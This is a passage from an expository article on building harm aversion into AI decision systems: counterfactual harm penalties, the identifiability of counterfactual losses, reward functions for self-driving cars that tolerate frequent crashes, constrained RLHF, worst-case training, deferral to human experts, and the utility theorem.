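The number λ (lambda) sets how averse the system is to harm. When λ is zero, the system maximises only expected utility. When λ is 1, it requires two units of extra benefit for every extra unit of harm. Treatment 1's score then stays at 0.8, while treatment 2's falls to 0.7.

The penalty applies only to losses that the system causes. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could multiply the investment by up to 20, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A harm-averse assistant takes the certain $10 if λ is above about 12, but below that it also multiplies the investment by 20.

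The choice of λ can therefore matter more than the decision to include harm at all, and a high λ can lead to more deaths. Suppose a treatment 3 cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, regardless of whether they would have recovered without treatment. Its expected harm is 0.05, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered. With λ = 3 it scores 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, so a system would choose treatment 1 instead, and ten more of every 100 patients would die. With λ = 10 it scores 0.4, which is worse than the 0.5 for no treatment. If no other treatment were available, the system would leave patients untreated, and half would die of the disease, to avoid killing the 5% who would have recovered without the drug.

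### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that the simpler remedy of counting deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1 fails in some environments. This holds whether developers write the remedy into an ordinary loss function or a system learns it from doctors' feedback.

Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the action taken, the facts of the case and the actual outcome. This includes every loss of the form L(x, h(x), y), however carefully developers choose the penalties. An action is needlessly harmful ("strictly harmful" in their terms) if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any such objective, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that a system optimizing the objective may choose a needlessly harmful action. Retraining the system on data from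 the changed environment does not prevent this.

The theorem requires at least three possible actions, one of which is the default. It also requires the outcome to matter enough that no action's worst result is better than another action's best result. This condition would fail for a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it. Richens and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

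The proof depends on environments that produce identical outcomes but different amounts of harm. Suppose treatments A and B both have a survival rate of 80%, compared with 50% for no treatment, and B has an expected harm of 0.1. In the first world, everyone who dies after treatment A would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. In the second, everyone who dies after treatment A would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.2. The death rates are the same in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes gives each treatment the same score in both. An objective that favours A is therefore needlessly harmful in the second world, where B does less harm, and one that favours B is needlessly harmful in the first, where A does none.

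By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that maximising the expected harm-penalised utility never leads to a needlessly harmful action if λ is above zero. But this proof assumes that the system has the true causal model of its environment. A harm-averse system in the example would need information about which of the two worlds it was in, and no amount of data on deaths would provide it. The theorems therefore show that avoiding this kind of harm requires information that outcomes can't supply, but they don't show how a system could get it. They also don't establish how likely a dangerous change is or how much harm would follow from it.

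### Doses of an antipsychotic drug

Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, that predicts how much a given daily dose improves patients' symptoms. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ = 100 the recommended dose fell to 17.3. Lowering the dose somewhat could reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. A 0.2% reduction in improvement was enough to halve the expected harm.

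The percentages don't show how small the harm was to begin with. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the average improvement at 19.3 milligrams is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about one patient in 240 would do worse on the drug than without it. Because the expected harm is so small, it takes a λ as high as 100 to lower the dose by two milligrams.

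The harm measured here includes only worse symptoms, not side effects. It also depends on how the model describes differences between patients. Richens and colleagues assume that the model's random term, which covers variation the dose does not explain, would be the same for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison. If part of it differed, more patients would do worse on the drug than they would without it. The rest of the variation comes from random effects, which in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials rather than between patients. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence that doctors are harming patients with doses that are too high.

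### What a trial can reveal about harm

The same problem affects the two treatments for the imaginary disease. A randomised trial would show that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment. It would not show which patients would survive both with and without treatment, because nobody can be both treated and untreated.

The survival rates still limit how many patients each treatment could harm. A treatment harms the patients who would live without it but die with it. Since 20% of patients die under each treatment, each harms at most 20%. Each could also harm nobody, because those 20% might all be among the 50% who would have died without treatment. The trial data are therefore consistent with treatment 2 harming nobody and treatment 1 harming 20% of patients, the reverse of what Richens and colleagues suppose.

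The difference between zero and 10% comes from the assumed causal model. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died of the disease, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it affected only those who would have recovered, it would harm 20% of patients. A doctor can see that a patient died of an allergic reaction, but not whether the patient would have survived the disease.

Better medical knowledge can sometimes narrow the range. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that trial data determine the amount of harm only if the outcome of at least one option is certain. Suppose a blood test could identify the patients who would recover without treatment. If 20% of those patients died when they received treatment 2, the treatment must have harmed exactly that 20%, or 10% of all patients. But doctors with such a test would not need a penalty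 for harm, because they could leave those patients untreated.

Another way to narrow the range, recommended by Judea Pearl and others, is to combine a trial with records of ordinary practice. Suppose 80% of patients survive when everyone receives treatment 2, but 90% survive when patients and doctors choose for themselves. If both groups come from the same population, at least 10% of patients must live when left to choose and die when everyone is treated. These patients would go untreated by choice, and the treatment would kill them. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a doctor can use the same data without estimating counterfactual harm, because if people who would decline the treatment do better without it, their reluctance is a good reason not to treat them.

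Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is often unknown. They suggest assuming the highest possible harm instead, which guarantees that the system is at least as cautious as its designers intended. In their example, however, this would give both treatments a harm of 0.2 and remove the reason for preferring treatment 1. With λ = 2, each treatment would score 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, below the 0.5 for no treatment. The system would then withhold treatment 1 as well, and 30 more of every 100 patients would die, even if that treatment never harmed anyone.

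### Which counterfactual losses data can support

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) shows exactly which forms of counterfactual loss have an average that data can determine. Such a loss can depend on a person's outcomes under every available decision, not just the one taken. Its average, called the counterfactual risk, is identifiable if any two possible worlds that produce the same data also have the same risk.

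They assume strong ignorability, a condition that a properly randomised trial meets. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision each person receives must be unrelated to how they would respond, and every decision must have some chance of being made. Under this condition, Koch and Imai prove that data can identify the difference in counterfactual risk between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive:

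loss = c(y₀, y₁, …) + w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + …

Here d is the decision and y₀, y₁ and so on are the outcomes the person would have under each option. Each term w depends on the decision and only one of these outcomes. The term c can depend on all the outcomes together but not on the decision, so it cancels out when we compare policies. Identifying the risk itself, rather than a difference in risk between policies, requires a loss that can be written without c.

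An additive loss works because a trial gives the distribution of outcomes under each option, which is enough to average each term w. To see why other losses fail, imagine two towns. In the first, half of the patients survive with or without treatment, and the other half die either way. In the second, treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A trial would have the same result in both towns, with half of the treated and half of the untreated patients surviving. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one should oppose treatment in the second town and be indifferent in the first, but they could not use the trial to determine which town they were in. An additive loss always gives the same recommendation in both towns.

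When the only outcomes are life and death, the penalty λh breaks this rule for any λ above zero. It applies when a patient would live without treatment but die with it, so it depends on both outcomes jointly. Koch and Imai show that an additive loss must treat the harm of killing a patient as equal to the benefit of saving one. They also prove that when only two decisions are available, every additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss. Trial data can then support a counterfactual loss only if an ordinary loss would give the same ranking.

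### More than two decisions

With three or more possible decisions, an additive loss can express something new. In one of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release an arrested person, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. A crime adds 1 to the loss, supervision adds 0.03 and detention adds 0.3. The judge also wants to avoid being needlessly harsh, so detention adds a regret of r for each milder option under which the person would have committed no crime. Supervision adds r/10 if the person would have committed no crime when released without it.

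In their numerical illustration, 40% of people would commit no crime if released and 45% would commit none under supervision, while detention prevents all crime. The expected losses are then:

| Decision | Expected loss | At r = 0 | At r = 0.4 | At r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Supervision | 0.58 + 0.04r | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Detention | 0.30 + 0.85r | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

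If the loss leaves out regret, detention is best. Supervision is best when r is between about 0.35 and 0.5, and release is best above that. The differences are small, and rounding hides them in the table. The judge needs to know only how often each option leads to crime, which a randomised study could show.

No ordinary loss could reproduce this in every population. If the only options were release and detention, the judge could reach the same decisions by giving each crime-free release a bonus of r instead of penalising needless detention. With supervision as a third option, the bonus would have to be r when comparing release with detention but r/10 when comparing release with supervision.

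The extra freedom has limits. If the judge also wanted to penalise crimes by released people who would have committed none under supervision, the data could not identify that penalty, because it depends on two outcomes jointly. Adding a third option also does not support the preference for treatment 1 over treatment 2. The two have the same survival rate, so an additive loss that treats them alike must give them the same average score.

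Koch and Imai describe one exception. Every counterfactual loss can take an additive form if outcomes are either good or bad and moving from one decision to the next never turns a good outcome into a bad one. For a drug, this means assuming that it never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so there would be no harm from the drug to measure.

### A rival definition of harm

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different definition in 2022, which Richens and colleagues restate and criticise. It uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause of the bad outcome. To test for actual causation, we ask whether another action would have led to a better outcome, and we may hold other facts fixed as they really were.

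This needs no special adjustment to handle a thief who acts just before another thief would have. We can hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, in which case Bob would have kept them if Alice had not stolen them. Beckers and colleagues objected that Richens and colleagues need a separate analysis for such cases and give no rule for when to use it.

Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless acts as harmful. In their counterexample, two enemy sharpshooters are watching a soldier drown in a river. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition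 implies that the officer harmed him.

The rival definition also compares an action with the best available alternative. It counts treatment 1 as harmful because some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2. In the causal model that Richens and colleagues assume, 16% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have survived with another option, and the same is true of treatment 2. Without further weighting, the rival measure would not distinguish the two treatments. This may be the right result for a doctor who could have known which treatment would work for each patient, but it isn't how people usually describe a drug's risks.

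Searching through every action and every set of facts to hold fixed also takes too much computation for all but small problems. It would not work for the drug doses, which can take any value in a range. Both definitions require the user to make an ethical choice by setting either a default action or a default level of well-being before calculating any harm.

### Objections from medicine

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that doctors should use counterfactual harm at all. They prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment harms a patient if it worsens the patient's expected outcome, given the relevant facts known beforehand. By this definition, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, and neither harms anyone in the example.

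Their argument draws on medical ethics, which often judges a doctor who imposes a risk by whether they met the standard of due care. Suppose a trial finds that a new drug has the same death rate as the old one. A doctor who prescribes the new drug has met that standard, even if some patients die who would have lived on the old one. If meeting the standard is enough to obey the rule "first, do no harm", the rule cannot forbid every counterfactual harm.

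Sarvet and Stensrud also question the idea that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would cure. They conclude that more people will generally die under the counterfactual approach, as happened when a harm-averse system rejected treatment 3. They quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who called the approach "dangerously misguided".

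Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil made a similar objection using a game of Russian roulette. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses their example. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a counterfactual utility gives 1 point if the player chooses the more dangerous gun and survives when the safer one would have killed them, but only half a point if they choose the safer gun and survive when the more dangerous one would have killed them. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the more dangerous gun has an expected score of 5/42 and the safer one has 3/42. Maximizing this utility therefore means choosing the gun that is more likely to kill.

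Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in other settings. Suppose 1/6 of arrested people would be rearrested after release and 1/7 after having to pay cash bail. Under the same assumption of independence, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people and causes it for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes than to the crimes it prevents. This is a good defence of asymmetric weights in some settings, but it also means developers cannot use one value of λ everywhere.

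A further objection is that counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Still latent (4), for 5/6 |
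| Strong antibiotics | Extensive drug resistance (2), for 1/2 | Cured with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Some drug resistance (3), for 5/6 | Fully cured (6), for 1/6 |

If a patient's results under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment with probability 7/12, weak antibiotics give a better outcome than strong ones with probability 7/12, and no treatment gives a better outcome than weak antibiotics with probability 25/36. A hospital that switched whenever a new option was more likely to help than to harm could therefore keep switching among the three forever. Sawant and Stensrud find no such problem with expected utility, because the average rank is 3.5 for every option.

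Their definition counts only whether a patient is worse off, whereas the formula of Richens and colleagues also counts by how much. The circle also depends on changing the baseline for each comparison. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences based on a counterfactual utility are consistent if they cover both what happened and what would have happened under every option. They accept that comparing options two at a time by their actual outcomes can produce circles.

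Keeping a single default removes the circle but gives the default an advantage, because an action never causes harm compared with itself. If we use the ranks as utilities and no treatment as the default, the expected harm is about 0.83 for strong antibiotics, 0.69 for weak ones and zero for no treatment. Since the average ranks are equal, the system recommends no treatment for any λ above zero. If strong antibiotics are the default, their expected harm is zero and that of each other option is about 0.83. A hospital that made strong antibiotics its standard treatment would therefore change the system's recommendation to strong antibiotics without learning anything new about its patients.

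## Rare, severe accidents and the limits of averages

A system that accounts for counterfactual harm still uses expected harm, which is an average over all possible outcomes. Averages suit frequent errors such as false alarms, but they are a poor guide to very rare, very severe accidents, because two systems can have the same expected harm even if only one of them ever kills anyone.

### Two policies with the same average

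A self-driving car chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. Suppose policy A causes a scrape with a cost of 1 on one trip in a hundred, and policy B causes a crash with a cost of 10,000 on one trip in a million. (At the US value of a statistical life, a death costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,420 repair.) Both policies cost 0.01 per trip on average, so a developer who minimises expected cost has no reason to prefer either.

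In practice the developer would probably choose B. A log of 10,000 trips under policy A would show about 100 scrapes, but a log of the same length under policy B would have only about a 1% chance of containing a crash. Otherwise, B's recorded harm would be zero. If the log contained a single crash, B's average harm would be 1 per trip, a hundred times the true figure. The developer would need about 3 million trips under B for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

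Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety does separate the two policies, because it ignores costs below its threshold for harm. A scrape is probably too mild to count, so policy A's expected harm is zero, while policy B's is still 0.01.

One way to make a formula respond to rare disasters is to average only the worst cases. Conditional value at risk at the 99% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of trips. Out of a million trips, that means the worst 10,000. Under policy A each of them costs 1. Under policy B one costs 10,000 and the others cost nothing, so the average is also 1. The policies differ only at stricter levels:

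| Level | Trips counted, per million | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Someone has to choose the level, and a developer who considers only a strict level may accept a lot of ordinary damage. A policy with a loss of 5 on every trip would score 5 at the 99.9% level and rank ahead of policy B, even though its average loss is 500 times policy B's.

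Conditional value at risk also needs data that the developer may not have. In a log of 10,000 trips, the worst 0.1% is ten trips, and under policy B all ten have zero loss in 99% of such logs. The measure gives more weight to disasters whose probabilities are known, but it does not reduce epistemic uncertainty.

### A crash or a parked car

Researchers who train driving systems by reinforcement learning have to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on such systems and examined ten of them closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. For each reward function, they then compared the total reward for a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked.

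They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers. In seven, the crash earned more than staying parked.

One of these seven reward functions gives the car up to 5 points for every tenth of a second, depending on its speed, and deducts 10 points for a collision. The deduction equals the points earned in two tenths of a second at the ideal speed. For a 125-metre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a total of 1,225 points for a completed trip, 601.5 for a crash halfway and −50 for staying parked until time runs out. Crashing halfway lowers the total mainly because it ends the trip, so the car earns no points for the second half. A crash just before the destination would lower the total by only about 1%.

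Another of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Most of the other researchers also worked in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Their reward functions would be dangerous if someone used them to train a car for real roads.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

The remaining two reward functions ranked staying parked above a certain crash. Real driving involves only a chance of crashing, so Knox and colleagues also calculated an indifference point for each function. This is the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. (One of the axioms of utility theory implies that such a point exists.) If G is the total reward and p is the probability of completing the trip, then at the indifference point

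G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the paper's illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of success, p, is 0.25, so driving scores better on average whenever the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 0.83 km.

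The two published functions are only somewhat stricter by this measure. One, for crossing intersections, allows a crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 0.11 km. The other, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, allows a crash for about every 25 successful 40-metre trips, or one every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would crash. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to allow for the alcohol. None of the nine reward functions required driving as safe as this. Even LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, would give driving a higher reward than staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

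The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor crashes, and 40 metres through a crowd is more dangerous than 40 metres of ordinary road. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The formula also shows how large a penalty would have to be. The number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point is

(G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

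For the intersection function, this ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about 5. By this estimate, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km, or once every 100,000 crossings of 20 metres. Requiring even that level of safety would mean raising the penalty for a collision from 10 points to about 180,000.

### Why the penalties stay small

Such a large penalty might stop the car from learning to drive. The car crashes often at the start of training, so staying still may earn it the most reward, and it may never get enough practice to improve.

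Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is a temporary aid to training, so the final reward function still represents what people want. The plan is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues did not test it.

There is some evidence that large penalties for accidents can make driving systems too cautious. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own driving system with several older ones. When the only reward was a penalty for collisions, training tended to produce cars that barely moved. Another reward function, with large safety penalties and an emphasis on smooth driving, produced cars that were comfortable but often too cautious. However, the penalty-only systems had no reward for making progress, so their failure does not show that a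 large penalty would also fail when combined with a reward for arriving.

How researchers choose penalties may matter as much as the worry about learning. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The penalty for a crash was therefore whatever worked with a particular algorithm, and might have little to do with how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward function in money instead, using official values for lives.

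Later reviews found many of the same problems. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report that the simplest reward functions subtract a fixed penalty for any collision, so a slow bump is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A few vary the penalty with the car's speed or with what it hits. Most of the functions they reviewed add up the terms for safety, progress and comfort. The only method they found for checking a whole reward function was the manual tests by Knox and colleagues.

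More recent work still uses these designs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a weighted sum as typical. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists small bonuses for each moment without a collision, which a parked car could also receive. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines distance, speed and lane position with a fixed penalty for crashing.

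Policy A has a collision on one trip in a hundred, and policy B has a collision on one trip in a million. Any fixed penalty for a collision makes B look 10,000 times as safe, so making the penalty larger would not help a developer choose between them.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a penalty that depends on severity, plus a smaller penalty for risky situations, such as having very little time left before a collision. The smaller penalty helps with rare accidents because near misses are more common than crashes, so the car can learn from them sooner. But it helps only with the kinds of accidents that also produce near misses. If policy B's crash comes from a sensor that fails without warning, the log may contain nothing to learn from.

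### A planner that estimates injuries

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how badly a collision would injure each person. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car, calculates the risk each creates for every road user, and chooses the path that minimizes its cost function.

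Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and the planner works out the probability from that. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model of serious injuries, which the researchers fitted to US crash records. It depends on where the impact lands and on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity:

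Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users, v_A and v_B their speeds, and α the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The researchers fitted one model for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life, and they did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury.

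The planner compares paths according to five principles:

- The average risk across all road users should be low.
- Differences in risk between road users should be small.
- The greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- Risk counts for somewhat less if it falls on people who are responsible for it, for example by breaking traffic rules.
- The car may exceed a maximum acceptable risk only if every available path does.

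The principle about the greatest possible harm applies most directly to rare accidents. Used alone, it would rank policy B far below policy A because it doesn't account for probability.

The principle about equal risk can lead a planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. On the first path, the passenger's risk is 0.001 and the cyclist's is 0.009. On the second, both have a risk of 0.009. If average risk and inequality have equal weights, the first path scores 0.005 + 0.008 = 0.013 and the second scores 0.009 + 0 = 0.009. The planner would choose the second, lower-scoring path if nothing else differed. With two road users, developers can avoid levelling down by giving inequality less than half the weight of average risk.

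Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some of which they chose for being dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Judging by the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish planner did, with a similar risk to the car itself. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in simulated accidents was similar for these two planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They could not test the principle about responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

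They leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide. A harder problem is that the planner's probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other road users will move. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, that person adds nothing to the calculated risk.

### Limits on expected harm

However large the penalty for harm, a system can offset it by earning enough reward elsewhere. With a hard limit, developers instead look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected harm is below a chosen level.

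Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. They asked raters which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the first judgement and a cost model on the second. Raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the researchers used these labels to train the cost model to give unsafe answers a cost above zero.

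Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero, but this is difficult to guarantee for every possible answer, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also points out. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost instead. During training, their method still subtracts a penalty for harm, but it adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. This lets developers choose how much harm to allow instead of guessing how heavily to penalise it.

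Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test questions, and people also rated the answers more helpful. Many of the questions were designed to provoke harmful answers, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate weights improved both, but by less than the adjustable weight did.

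A limit on the average still allows rare disasters. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which is below a limit of zero. Similarly, a limit of 0.01 per trip would allow both policy A and policy B.

Chittepu and colleagues have since proposed two stricter versions, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises. One requires the limit to hold with high probability, to account for the uncertainty from estimating the cost from a small sample. The other constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, so it can also restrict rare, severe harms. But people may later ask questions unlike any in the training data, and developers cannot learn from either version how harmful the answers to those would be.

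### Separate limits for dangerous situations

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, people position their cars slightly differently, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting these differences better. Because hazards are so rare, this improvement can outweigh much worse behaviour in them when the loss is averaged. If developers know that a situation is rare and dangerous, they can set a separate limit for it.

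Suppose that one situation in 100,000 is a hazard and that two models have these losses:

| | Ordinary driving | Hazards | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother model | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| Safer model | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The overall average favours the smoother model, although its loss in hazards is 50 times as high.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose giving each requirement its own loss, its own data and its own maximum acceptable loss. In this example, the limits might be 1.05 for ordinary driving and 0.2 for hazards, so the safer model would meet both and the smoother one would not. Training aims to reduce the share of requirements that the model fails, so once a model meets the limit for ordinary driving, further improvement there cannot make up for a failure in hazards. Developers can give hazards a large weight in this share, however rarely they occur on the road.

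They also calculate how much testing this takes when losses run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model exceeds its limits by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. If it were tested on 120 randomly chosen requirements with 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples in total, it would pass everything at most 5% of the time. But if the loss is the probability of a collision, an excess of 0.1 means ten more crashes per 100 hazards than the limit allows. Reducing the permitted excess to 0.001 raises the total to about 42 million examples. In practice, only a simulator could supply that many, and the results would depend on how realistic it was.

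Their method repeatedly trains a new model, each time giving more weight to the limits that the previous model exceeded. The finished system picks one of these models at random for each use. If some single model could meet every limit with room to spare, and training works well enough at each step, the system meets all the limits it was trained on. But this guarantee covers the average over all the models, so one of them could exceed the limit for collisions if the others were safe enough to compensate.

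Separate limits work well for hazards that developers have thought of, but they only partly address epistemic uncertainty. Developers can test a model on requirements that were not used in training to learn whether it meets new requirements of the same general kind. The guarantees do not cover a hazard that the whole collection of requirements leaves out, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a collection that represents what people want.

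### Training for the worst case

When developers know what conditions a car could face but not how likely each one is, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend comparing models by their worst result across those conditions. They relate this to the safety reserves engineers use when they build a structure to carry more than its expected load.

Suppose a manufacturer has two policies and does not know how often its cars will meet ice. The expected costs per 1,000 trips are:

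| | Ice is rare | Ice is common |
|---|---|---|
| Faster policy | 10 | 100 |
| Slower policy | 30 | 40 |

Varshney and Alemzadeh give two formulas for comparing the policies. The first measures how far each policy's cost can exceed the best possible cost in the same conditions. If these are the only policies available, the faster policy can exceed the best by 60 and the slower one by only 20, so the manufacturer should choose the slower one. The second formula uses the ratio of each policy's cost to the best possible cost. The faster policy can cost 2.5 times as much as the best and the slower one 3 times as much, so under this formula the manufacturer should choose the faster one.

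Neither formula needs a probability for ice, so worst-case training addresses epistemic uncertainty directly, which a larger penalty or a limit on average harm cannot do. But the manufacturer still has to list the possible conditions, estimate the costs in each, and choose between the formulas, which can give different results.

The list can be too long as well as too short. If it includes that any pedestrian may jump in front of the car at any moment, the best policy may be never to move. Geisslinger and colleagues mention this "freezing robot problem" as a reason why anyone who puts self-driving cars on the road must accept some risk of collision.

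### Declining to predict

A model can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Suppose a pneumonia classifier can refer patients to a radiologist who is always right. A missed case has a loss of 99, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a referral has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of pneumonia is p, treating without a referral has an expected loss of 1 − p, and not treating has an expected loss of 99p. Referral therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.5% and 50%.

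This rule works if the probabilities are right. It does little to protect a patient whose X-ray is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier might give that patient a probability of 0.1% based on almost no evidence, and a doctor following the rule would send them home.

Varshney and Alemzadeh make a similar criticism of the usual practice, in which a model declines cases close to the boundary between its two answers. Where there are many training examples, the boundary runs through the region where ill and healthy patients look alike, so cases near it are doubtful. But where there are few or none, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the model, and distance from it is a poor measure of how reliable an answer is. They recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. Declining therefore helps with epistemic uncertainty only if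 the developers also check how unfamiliar each case is.

It also requires someone with time to take over. A radiologist can look at an X-ray an hour later, but a car may have to react within milliseconds. For decisions that fast, Varshney and Alemzadeh see only options like a dead man's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go of it. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause the kind of crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

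## Whether one number can represent every kind of harm

Deciding whether a car should stop on a motorway means weighing the risk of hitting someone ahead against the risk of a crash from behind. Penalties, limits and worst-case formulas all start by giving each possible outcome a number. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 what conditions someone's preferences must meet for one number to be enough. The harms themselves don't need to have anything in common, though many people object that death, pain and lost freedom are too different for one scale.

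### The utility theorem

The theorem concerns how a person ranks lotteries, which here means options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person thinks that one is worse or that they are equally bad.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as bad as Y, and Y is at least as bad as Z, then X is at least as bad as Z.
- Continuity: if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as bad as Y.
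- Independence: if X is worse than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is worse than the same toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is and however biased the coin.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some loss function L ranks every lottery as they do, so that the worse of two lotteries always has the higher expected loss. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern used utility, which is a loss with the sign reversed.)

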